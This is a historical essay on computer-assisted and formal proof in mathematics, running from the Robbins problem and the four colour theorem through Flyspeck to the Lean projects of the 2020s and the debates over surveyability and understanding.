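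Two workshops followed, in 1994 and 1995, and then the project stalled. In a 2007 paper, Wiedijk gave two main reasons. Very few people were formalising mathematics, because a fully formal library had no compelling use. Formal mathematics also looked like computer code rather than mathematics, so mathematicians were not drawn to it.

The contrast with industry supports the point about usefulness. A mistake in a theorem rarely costs anybody much money, but Intel's faulty division had been expensive. Moore records that in the 1990s the chip maker AMD decided to verify all its floating-point units mechanically. The amount of work alone was probably not decisive. Wiedijk estimated elsewhere that a formal library of undergraduate mathematics would take about 140 person-years, only seven times the effort that later went into the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. His complaint about how formal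 proofs look seems less important in hindsight, since Lean's library later attracted many mathematicians although its proofs also look like code.

The manifesto also asked people to give up their own systems, or at least to connect them. Mizar, HOL, Isabelle and Coq had different logics and separate libraries, and each group had good reasons to keep improving its own system.

### The Robbins problem

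Two years after the manifesto, a fully automatic prover settled a question that had defeated mathematicians for about sixty years. It concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the American mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define it. Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". Two of the equations allow the terms of a sum to be regrouped and reordered, and the third is

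n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins soon proposed a slightly shorter equation in its place:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

The new equation holds in Boolean algebra because n(x + y) means "neither x nor y" and n(x + n(y)) means "y but not x". One or the other is true exactly when x is false, so denying both gives x. The hard question was whether this equation, with the other two, implies all the laws of Boolean algebra. Neither Huntington nor Robbins could find a proof or a counterexample. The logician Alfred Tarski also worked on the problem and gave it to students.

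Steve Winker, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, had reduced the problem to the easier one of showing that every system obeying Robbins's equations contains two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). In Boolean algebra, D can be "false", because adding it changes nothing, but no such element appears in Robbins's equations.

William McCune, also at Argonne, worked on the problem with EQP, a prover he had written for equations. Like SAM's AUTO-LOGIC, EQP combined equations to get new ones and used them to simplify each other. It also treated sums that differ only in order or grouping as the same. A sum of four different terms can be written in 120 ways, so this avoided a lot of repetition. McCune also had EQP discard equations above a certain length. In October 1996, after a run of about eight days that used some 30 megabytes of memory, EQP proved the condition that Winker's theorem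 required, and so showed that all Robbins algebras are Boolean.

Robbins had posed the question, Winker had supplied the reduction, and McCune had designed the search and chosen its settings, but EQP found the decisive argument without human guidance during the run. In 1958 Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. This proof came after 38 years, and the theorem's importance is debatable, but good mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it. Like SAM's Lemma, the problem had a few short equations as axioms, and automatic provers were at their best on such problems.

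EQP's proof was short enough to check by hand but hard to learn from. Its equations contain deeply nested n's and give little hint of why anyone would write them down. The *aut 4.1 manual*, which documents a later checker for Automath, describes resolution proofs as quite foreign to the way a person would prove something, and this was true of EQP's proof. Bernd Dahn published a simplified version in 1998, and Louis Kauffman devised a notation with boxes to make the nesting easier to see. These efforts made the argument easier to follow, but it does not seem to have led to a new method that mathematicians could use elsewhere. Mathematicians did learn the answer, and they learned that this kind of search could succeed where they had not.

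### Automatic provers inside proof assistants

Automatic provers were good at searching for proofs but had no good way to divide a large theorem into parts. Users of proof assistants could plan a large proof but spent much of their time on steps that any mathematician would call obvious. De Bruijn had argued in 1991 that a checker should fill small gaps itself and find the earlier results it needed. LCF's design offered a safe way to do this, because an outside prover could search for the proof and the kernel would check whatever it returned.

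In 1999 Joe Hurd connected the prover Gandalf to HOL on this principle. The best-known later example is Sledgehammer, which Paulson's group built for Isabelle in the following decade. A user who is stuck on a goal can call it with one command:

1. Sledgehammer picks out a few hundred facts from the library that look relevant to the goal.
2. It translates them and the goal into the simpler logic that automatic provers use.
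3. Several provers, running in parallel, look for a proof.
4. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer notes which facts it used, often only a handful.
5. A smaller prover inside Isabelle proves the goal again from those facts, and the kernel checks each step.

An error in the translation or in an outside prover will at worst make step 5 fail. In 2010 Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow tried Sledgehammer on 1,240 goals from existing Isabelle proofs, and three provers together solved nearly half of them within two minutes. People had already reduced these goals to a manageable size, so the result does not show that the provers could have proved half of the theorems alone. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* lists this use of automatic provers among Isabelle's distinctive strengths, along with its automatic search for counterexamples, which can save a user from trying to prove something false.

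The user still chooses the theorem, the definitions and the intermediate statements, but no longer has to remember the names of thousands of lemmas. De Bruijn hoped that a machine that filled a gap would return the missing proof in the author's own language. Sledgehammer usually returns a single line that names the facts it needed. From that line the user can learn which earlier results are sufficient, but has to work out how they fit together.

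## Proofs too long to read and the dispute over understanding, 1976 to 2017

In June 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois finished a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border, not just a point, have different colours. Francis Guthrie had raised the question in 1852. The proof took 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could check all of it by hand.

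### How the proof works

Appel and Haken built on the work of Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a mistaken proof in 1879. Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and took one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. He showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours, and then tried to show that the smallest five-colour map cannot have one. For a country with four neighbours, his argument is correct:

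1. Leave the country out and colour the rest with four colours. If the neighbours use only three, the fourth is free for the missing country.
2. Otherwise the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, say in that order around it. Starting from the red neighbour, find every country that can be reached through red and green countries only.
3. If these do not include the green neighbour, swap red and green in all of them. The red neighbour turns green, and red is free.
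4. If they do include it, a chain of red and green countries separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow in the countries reached from the blue neighbour then frees blue.

For five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that one can spoil the other.

Later mathematicians tried to use larger groups of countries, called configurations, in place of the country with five neighbours. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain one of them, which is impossible, so no such map exists.

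The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch found a way to prove that a list is unavoidable. Each country with k neighbours gets an electrical charge of 6 − k. If three countries meet at every corner, the charges always add up to 12. Suppose that every country has at least five neighbours, and that no country with five touches another with five or one with six. Each country with five neighbours has a charge of 1, gives a fifth of it to each neighbour and ends with 0. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and could become positive only if at least six of them had five neighbours each, but then two of those six would touch. Countries with eight or more start too low to become positive. No country then has a positive charge, but the total is still 12, which is impossible. Every map of this kind whose countries all have at least five neighbours must therefore contain one of these pairs.

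Neither pair is known to be reducible, so Appel and Haken needed much larger configurations and more complicated rules for moving charge. To test a configuration, a program goes through the colourings of the ring of countries around it and checks that each extends inwards, either directly or after swaps like Kempe's. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, and a ring of fourteen has 199,291.

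### The program that surprised its authors

In their 1977 article for *Scientific American*, Appel and Haken described several years of "man-machine dialogue". From late 1972 they ran a program that moved charge around and listed the resulting configurations. They studied the output, changed the rules and ran the program again. At first they could predict what it would do. By early 1975 it was combining the tricks they had taught it into strategies often cleverer than their own, and they compared it to a chess-playing machine.

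They nevertheless abandoned this program at the end of 1975, because its whole structure needed changing, and moved the charges by hand from then on. They had learned how to do the work from the program, but it is not part of the published proof. The computer's part in that proof was the routine testing of configurations.

Appel and Haken analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand while computers tested more than 2,000 configurations. According to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016), their preprint listed 1,936 reducible configurations, and the published version listed 1,482 after they removed repetitions. Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes in 700 pages of working, most of them typing errors, and corrected all but fifty herself. One referee then went through the movement of charge with Appel, and another tested the configurations with an independent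 program.

When Haken presented the proof in Toronto that August, the audience applauded politely. One department head refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof, since whoever found it would not be the first to prove the theorem.

### Tymoczko's experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four colour proof had brought experiment into mathematics. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. A traditional proof is convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning a person can go through it. The four colour proof is convincing and formalisable but not surveyable, because no one could work through its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept the result of those calculations because they believe that the computer and its program work,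 and their evidence for that is empirical. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first mathematical theorem known from experience and that the idea of proof had to change.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A proof that is too hard for a particular reader is not a different kind of proof. That is true, but Tymoczko can still ask how anyone knows the theorem, which Teller's distinction does not settle.

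Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker gave a better answer, arguing that calculation by hand also rests on empirical evidence. A person who has checked a hundred pages of algebra trusts that her attention did not lapse on page 60 and that she copied each line correctly. By Tymoczko's standard, mathematicians had for centuries known many theorems partly from experience. The Lehmers' 1962 theorem on cubic residues had also depended on a computer in this way before the four colour theorem did.

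The difference that remains from Tymoczko's argument is one of degree, though it is large. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take someone about five years of full-time work. This does not make the computer less reliable than a person. Edward Swart, who had worked on the problem himself, pointed out that people get tired and computers do not. Swart (1980) also argued that mathematical truths are a priori however people arrive at them.

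### Thurston's question

The American geometer William Thurston thought that the argument about correctness missed the point. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed that mathematicians separate speculation from rigorous proof, and used Thurston's work as an example of speculation. Thurston (1994) replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending himself.

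Thurston asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He rejected "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" as a starting point because it assumes that there is one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of proving theorems. He thought the unease about the four colour proof came from wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He compared this to a beginner printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that the list was not what they wanted.

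Thurston thought understanding takes many forms. He listed ways to think of a derivative, among them the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best linear approximation to a function, and what the function looks like under an ever stronger microscope. A formal definition makes these look alike, but a student has to learn each separately. Understanding is also hard to pass on. Specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, with gestures and pictures, but the same proof takes an hour in a lecture and 15 to 20 pages in print. An outsider may not understand any of these versions.

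Thurston's main evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped choosing it. Thurston thought many approachable questions remained. He blamed people leaving the field partly on his papers, which recorded conclusions in a forbidding style and left out the background needed to follow them. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and to get credit for theorems of their own.

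He took a different approach to his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds. He then spent his time explaining how he thought. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish proofs, which left room for others to find their own, and the subject flourished. He concluded that mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof, and predicted that a proof of the full conjecture would probably not extend his. Grigori Perelman's proof, released in 2002 and 2003, did use a quite different method.

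### Which of his claims are matters of fact

Thurston's central claim is partly a value judgement, so no observation could refute someone who thinks theorems are worth having even if nobody understands them. He also half-seriously defined mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", which excludes machines.

His reading of the four colour dispute, by contrast, is a factual claim, and the evidence only partly supports it. The mathematician Ian Stewart did complain that the proof made the theorem look like a "monstrous coincidence". But Appel told the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that an early audience at Berkeley doubted the proof was correct, with people over forty distrusting the computer and people under forty distrusting the 700 pages of hand calculation.

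His account of foliations is also factual, but it is harder to test because it covers one field and comes from the person at its centre. His second subject is a suggestive comparison, but the two subjects differed in more than how he published. A better test would follow many fields after a sudden run of strong results and compare those where the authors explained their work with those where they did not. The four colour problem gives a little evidence on the other side, since first-rate mathematicians returned to it in the 1990s, despite the department head's fears.

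Thurston also claimed that mathematicians find errors mainly by thinking critically about ideas, and that this works well. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, which experts quickly believed because of its main ideas. Checking the details then exposed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994 while keeping the overall approach. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that Thurston had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising", meaning making clear in print what has been proved.

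Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says?*, object to drawing general conclusions about mathematics from one famous person's testimony. They describe an experiment in which 109 mathematicians judged a short proof from elementary calculus. Of these, 29 called it valid and 80 called it invalid. Some may have read it too quickly, and they judged it alone, whereas Thurston was describing a community whose members talk to each other. The result still makes it risky to rely on individual readers.

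### Gonthier's formal proof

Doubts about Appel and Haken's proof centred more on the charges they had moved by hand than on the computer's work. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up checking the argument after a week and spent a year finding their own. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) announced a simpler proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge, compared with Appel and Haken's 487 rules. The four mathematicians used a computer for both parts of the work because they trusted it more than checking by hand.

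Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, was still not satisfied. He points out in *Formal Proof* (2008) that running a program many times gives weak evidence, because each run repeats any mistake the programmer made. In 2000 he proved in the proof assistant Coq that part of Robertson's program was correct, but he then had to ask whether he had defined "correct" properly. The only way to be sure was to formalise the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005.

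Gonthier wrote the test for reducible configurations as a function inside Coq and proved a general theorem that any configuration for which it returns "true" is reducible. Proving a particular configuration reducible then requires only citing this theorem and having Coq run the function. For one configuration, this replaced about 20 million cases with two short commands. Because Gonthier proved that the test works, his readers need to trust only Coq and the statement of the theorem, whereas Appel and Haken's readers had to trust the program.

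Gonthier also had to do without pictures. He represented a map by a finite set of points called darts, at the corners of the countries, and three functions that move from dart to dart. Applying all three in turn always leads back to the starting dart. This structure was already known, but his criterion for when such a map can be drawn in the plane seems to be new. He concluded that formalisation "compels us to understand why a proof works".

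### Kepler's conjecture and its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the grocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. Roughly, Hales assumed that a denser packing exists and studied the cluster of spheres around a single sphere. A computer listed the patterns such a cluster could have, and further calculations ruled out each one.

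The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to twelve referees. *Science* reported that after four years they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not complete the check. According to the mathematics magazine *Plus*, the *Annals* decided to treat the computer parts of such proofs as essentially uncheckable and similar to scientific experiments. One of the leading journals had thus adopted a position close to Tymoczko's. The *Annals* published Hales's paper in 2005.

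Hales had already launched a project in 2003 to remove the remaining doubt. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He first reorganised the argument, partly around a simpler geometric construction by Christian Marchal, and published it in 2012 as a blueprint for the people writing the formal proof. The team used Isabelle to check the list of patterns and HOL Light for nearly everything else. The hardest inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. The team finished in August 2014, and Hales and 21 co-authors published the result in 2017. Because the parts came from two proof assistants, a reader also has to check that the list means the same thing in both.

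Harris (2021), in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, dates the acceptance of formal verification in mainstream mathematics from this project.

### What the formal proofs answered

The formal proofs gave the referees what they had lacked. They also met a need that Thurston had recognised when he wrote that people sometimes want a validated result to quote and rely on without learning its proof. He had called formalisation a very worthwhile project that would "help simplify and clarify mathematics", and the work of Gonthier and Hales bears this out. Flyspeck took 20 work-years, which bears out his warning about the effort involved. He had expected the difficulty to come from a huge number of interdependent choices of definition.

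But Thurston also wanted a proof to give its readers a way of thinking. Gonthier came to understand the structure of the four colour argument better, and someone who studies his article can too. Both learn that a search found a list of 633 reducible configurations, but not why such a list should exist. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, observes that no proof yet lets a person see why four colours are enough. A short explanation may not exist, in which case Thurston's complaint would be about the theorem itself, and no choice of method could answer it.

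Paulson (2023) argues in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that a proof in a proof assistant is automatically formalised and unusually convincing, and that some such proofs are surveyable, especially those written in languages designed for people to read. This is a good defence of formal proof in general, but it does not cover the 20 million cases. Harris worries that only the author and the machine will need to understand a proof. He thinks mathematicians use rigorous proofs to develop heuristics that lead them to new proofs, and that a certificate of correctness contributes little to this.

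### How mathematicians and programs adjusted to each other

In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), MacKenzie asks whether proof is formal deduction or a social process by which people come to agree. The book's reviewer in American Scientist found that he lets both sides make their case. Another reviewer, Groce, calls the book a less polemical development of a 1979 paper by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to trust theorems by discussing and reusing them, and that nobody would do this with long formal proofs about computer programs. Thurston later described mathematical knowledge similarly.

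Appel and Haken adapted their proof of the four colour theorem to the computers they had. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls that Haken, a former Siemens engineer, treated the problem more like an engineering project than a delicate proof. Appel and Haken gave each configuration at most 90 minutes on one computer or 30 on a faster one. If the program had not proved it reducible by then, they dropped it and changed their list of configurations. Which configurations the proof used therefore depended partly on the speed of the university's computers.

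The historian Stephanie Dick found a similar exchange at Argonne, where Winker and McCune worked. Her *AfterMath* (2011) describes how researchers there used the prover AURA in the 1970s and 1980s to make new contributions to pure mathematics. These came out of what she calls negotiations between the people and the program, which also changed the researchers' mathematical intuition. Harrison and colleagues, drawing on her work, note that designers of automatic provers studied the provers' runs in detail and tuned the programs accordingly, so they could learn even from a prover that ran without interruption.

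Harris quotes Dick's observation that people who wrote theorem-proving software gave mathematical objects "computational properties", and asks whether the objects already had them. Mathematicians had studied maps made of darts before Gonthier needed them, which suggests that the objects sometimes had these properties already.

Bledsoe, the Texas mathematician who built a prover with readable goals, resisted this kind of adjustment. According to *Naturalizing Deduction*, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's description of Dick's research, he rejected powerful methods designed for computers because he did not want machines to reason in ways that people could not read. The Argonne group accepted such methods, and their solution of the Robbins problem was as hard to read as Bledsoe had feared.

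## Lean and large formalisation projects, 2013 to 2025

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to prove that computer programs do what they should, since testing can miss mistakes. According to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, he was not trying to solve a problem in mathematics. But like Automath, Lean treats a proof as an expression whose type is the statement it proves, so it could check theorems too.

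Mathematicians probably took up Lean because some of them, notably Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, set out to formalise the mathematics their colleagues used. Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalised the definition of a perfectoid space, a recent and intricate object from number theory, to show that Lean could express it. Lean's logic does not explain its adoption, because it is close to the logic of Coq, which had already handled serious mathematics that most mathematicians admired but ignored. In 2012, for example, Gonthier's team finished using Coq to check the odd-order theorem, a result about groups whose original proof fills 255 pages.

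Some mathematicians also had a practical need for software that could check long proofs. Kontorovich (2025) explains in *The Shape of Math To Come* that proofs in analytic number theory run to scores of pages, and that one wrong minus sign in the middle can ruin the result. He could check his algebra with a computer algebra system and then stop worrying about it, and he wanted similar software to track the logic of a whole paper.

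### A shared library

In 2017 Lean's users began mathlib, a single library for all of mathematics. Its contributors state each result as generally as they can, so that others can use it as widely as possible. Kontorovich tells friends who cannot read the files even in their own field that the files are not meant for teaching.

As Lean grew, new versions often broke proofs written for older ones. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) highlights this problem in its review of Kevin Hartnett's history of Lean. In 2023 volunteers finished moving the whole library, by then about a million lines, from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) reported in March that the library held more than 260,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions, and that its maintainers had received over $10 million, mostly from the financier Alex Gerko.

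A new piece of mathematics enters the library in four stages:

1. The contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request, on the website GitHub.
2. A server compiles the library with the change. This shows whether the new proofs are valid and whether any old ones now fail.
3. Reviewers read the definitions and statements. They ask whether the library already has the result, whether it could be more general and whether it fits the files around it.
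4. A maintainer approves the change, and a program merges it.

Since the kernel has checked the proofs, the reviewers can spend their time on judgement, as de Bruijn had hoped referees would.

### What the user sees

Davis's theorem of 1954, that the sum of two even numbers is even, takes six lines in Lean:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) : ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
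  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

The first line gives the theorem's name, variables and assumptions. Here m and n are natural numbers, hm is the assumption that m is twice some number, and hn is the same assumption about n. The statement to prove follows the last colon, and "by" marks the start of a proof written with tactics. As the user types, a panel beside the text shows the known facts and the remaining goal.

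| After this line | New facts | Remaining goal |
|---|---|---|
| theorem … by | hm and hn | ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c |
| obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm | a number a, with ha : m = 2 * a | unchanged |
| obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn | a number b, with hb : n = 2 * b | unchanged |
| use a + b | none | m + n = 2 * (a + b) |
| rw [ha, hb] | none | 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) |
| ring | none | No goals |

The only idea is in "use a + b", where the user says which number c should be. The next line substitutes what the user knows about m and n, and the tactic "ring" proves identities of ordinary algebra.

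A user who gets stuck on a proof can write "sorry" in place of the rest. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally, with a warning, and other proofs can use it. Large projects depend on this, because one person can state a lemma with "sorry" as its proof and somebody else can prove it later.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a number theorist at Bonn and a Fields medallist, challenged the Lean community to check a theorem of his own. He and Dustin Clausen wanted to replace topological spaces, the standard way to describe nearness and continuity, because they combine badly with algebra. For example, one copy of the real numbers can have the usual notion of nearness, and a second can have one in which no two numbers are near each other. The map sending each number in the second copy to itself in the first is continuous and matches the two copies one to one.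 In algebra, such a map would normally make the copies equivalent, but here they are not. In the replacement theory, whose objects are called condensed sets, a third object records the difference.

The theory worked well for other number systems, and the theorem extends it to the real numbers. It states that certain Ext groups, which measure the ways to join two objects into a larger one, are all zero. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze wrote that he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and that he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world had stopped before reaching it. He was about 99.9 per cent sure, but had "some small lingering doubts". Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading the proof, so a mistake might never be found. He also worried that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full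 marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and top mathematicians had once accepted a proof of his that contained a fatal error.

Commelin led the work, with Adam Topaz contributing much of the algebra. By January 2021 they and Buzzard had stated the central technical theorem in Lean, and by June the team had proved it. The full theorem took another year, partly because mathlib lacked much of the general theory of Ext needed to state it. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced the project's completion on 14 July 2022, a year and a half after the challenge. It names eighteen people who worked on the formalisation and six more who gave technical help.

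The proof was correct, apart from small slips. Scholze also learned something, as he explained in a second post on Buzzard's Xena blog in June 2021. The theorem involves a number p below 1, which makes its geometry awkward. For p = ½, the "unit ball" in the plane consists of the points (x, y) with √|x| + √|y| at most 1. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, (½, ½), where the sum is about 1.41. A convex region contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so this ball is not convex, and much of analysis relies on convexity.

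Scholze's proof avoided this problem by moving from the real numbers to certain series with whole-number coefficients, but when he issued the challenge he did not understand why that helped. The formalisers needed a good deal of convex geometry to prove one standard lemma. Watching them work, he realised that the move turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. Quanta Magazine reports that the team also found a cleaner proof.

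This is the best evidence in the record for Gonthier's claim that formalisation forces people to understand why a proof works, but it is the testimony of one person, who already knew the proof better than anyone. He supported the people who wrote the Lean code rather than writing it himself, and may have learned as much from their questions as from the program.

### Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa and the blueprint

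On 9 November 2023 Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, released a proof of Katalin Marton's polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. Tao's project to formalise the proof took about three weeks. The conjecture concerns strings of n bits, which are added position by position without carrying, so that 0110 + 1100 = 1010. Let A be a set of such strings, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A.

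If A is a subspace, meaning that it contains 0 and every sum of two of its members, then A + A is no larger than A. The theorem gives a partial converse. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subspace no larger than A will cover A. For K = 2, the bound is 8,192 copies, however large A is.

Tao organised the formalisation around a blueprint, using software that Massot had written in 2020. A blueprint is a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, split into small statements. Each statement lists the earlier ones it depends on and links to its counterpart in Lean. The software draws a graph with a bubble for each definition or lemma and an arrow for each dependency, and colours the bubbles to show progress. Blue marked a lemma that somebody could probably prove in one or a few sittings without having read the paper.

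Tao posted lists of open tasks in the Lean community's chat forum, where volunteers claimed lemmas to prove. Once a volunteer had replaced a lemma's "sorry" with a proof, a server recompiled the project before the change was merged. Tao observed that contributors could prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall proof, while mathematicians who did could improve the blueprint without knowing how Lean works. According to Plus' *Proof assistants part 2*, about thirty people took part, including computer scientists and some who just enjoyed puzzles.

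Lean accepted the whole proof on 5 December. Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, estimated that he had written about 5 per cent of the code. He spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating people. The interesting parts of the argument were fairly easy to formalise, and the "obvious" steps took longest, especially the basic properties of independent random variables. In the same discussion, Rémy Degenne said he had written more than 5,000 lines, none of them for the main part of the paper, to supply background about entropy that mathlib lacked.

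The paper's authors gained little beyond certainty, since the work turned up only very minor typos. Volunteers gained a way into research, though many would have seen only one lemma, not the whole argument. One hobbyist wrote that Lean was the first place since college where they had found a way to engage with mathematics. Massot thought the blueprint could teach students who had no expert to ask, and that writing one in detail adds to mathematical understanding. In his experience, vague understanding slows a formalisation more than technical trouble with Lean does.

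The formal proof also made later improvements easier to check. By May 2025 the project had verified a version with the exponent 9 instead of 12, thanks mainly to Sébastien Gouëzel. Its members were by then also moving the general-purpose parts into mathlib.

Massot wrote that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared online during the three weeks, so formalisation was still about a thousand times too slow to keep up. A Scholze or a Tao could announce a project and get fifteen helpers at once, he wrote, but "it simply doesn't work otherwise". Another Lean project, on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished the same week, but it had fewer people and had progressed much more slowly. Commelin added that nobody knew how the profession would credit formalisers or whether the work would help them get jobs.

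In September 2025 Kontorovich still could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. He thought mathematics was growing faster than the formal libraries, so they would never catch up unless automation sped up formalisation. AI systems that write formal proofs have since made it more likely that the libraries will catch up.

### The Equational Theories Project

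Scholze and Tao had brought finished proofs to Lean, but in September 2024 Tao launched a project to answer open questions. He and the other organisers chose the problem partly because many people and programs could share the work.

The problem concerns magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation need not follow any other rules, so every group is a magma. A magma may also obey a law, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. That gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

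Some implications between laws are easy to settle. If x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z, then every product equals x ◇ x, so the law x ◇ y = z ◇ w follows. Showing that one law does not imply another requires a magma that satisfies the first but not the second. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law. On the elements 0 and 1, let x ◇ y be 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1, while (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0.

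One such table can settle a great many questions. If it obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, it refutes 459,400 implications. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe how the participants and their programs divided the rest:

- About 37 per cent of the implications are true. People proved very few of these by hand. Automated provers found most of the proofs that the project needed, and a program translated them into Lean.
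- Computers refuted most of the false ones by trying small multiplication tables and simple formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by.
- About two dozen false implications resisted all this and required special constructions. People often built an infinite magma one entry at a time, under extra rules that prevented a later contradiction. Provers helped them find out which rules were safe to add.

The hardest case took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. By 14 April 2025 the project had settled every question.

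The team formalised only 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations in Lean, because the rest of the 22 million answers follow from these. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the order of every product turns one true implication into another. Programs outside Lean derive the remaining answers, so Lean's kernel has not checked that step, although the team could in principle prove it in Lean as well.

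More than fifty people contributed to the project, many of them strangers to one another. In earlier online collaborations a moderator had to read everything, which would have been impractical here. Because Lean checked the proofs, the project could accept them from anyone, including people using AI tools, and it ran extra checkers to catch proofs that exploited a loophole. Contributors claimed tasks on GitHub, where a program made sure that only one person held each task. Nobody had the proofs in advance, so the blueprint became a record of the methods rather than a plan.

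People understood some of what they found, though for most of the 22 million answers there may be little to understand beyond whether the implication holds. They rewrote one proof, previously known only in versions found by computers, so that a person could follow it. They also discovered a family of magmas, the weak central groupoids, whose finite examples all seem to have n² or 2n² elements, and nobody yet knows why. For finite magmas, they could not settle one implication and its mirror image, and they conjecture that it is false.

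The tools have been used outside the project. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4 (2026)* uses the project's program for turning an automated prover's output into Lean.

### Who decides what goes in

The number theorist Michael Harris has been a persistent critic of these efforts. In a 2021 talk he asked who would decide whether mathematicians may still publish without a machine's approval. He compared this with the typesetting system LaTeX. Professional typists once prepared mathematical manuscripts, but with little debate publishers came to expect authors to do it themselves. If formal proof becomes just as compulsory, he argued, machines will take over the painstaking part of refereeing and referees will lose the skill. He also worried that an early choice of definition in one program would become hard to undo. In Scientific American's *Should Machines Replace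 Mathematicians?* he warned of a "stunted vision" of mathematics as a product.

Lean users answered Harris at length in their chat forum, and he replied in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. In *Replies to my fan mail*, he conceded a point to Filippo Nuccio, who had objected that Harris could not speak for all pure mathematicians. Harris objected to the belief that everyone must eventually adopt formalisation, though he admitted that nobody in the forum was advocating this. He had no objection to people who find it interesting or fun. Money from the technology industry troubled him more. He wrote that one colleague shared his reservations about such work but could not voice them in public because of a confidentiality agreement with a Silicon Valley company.

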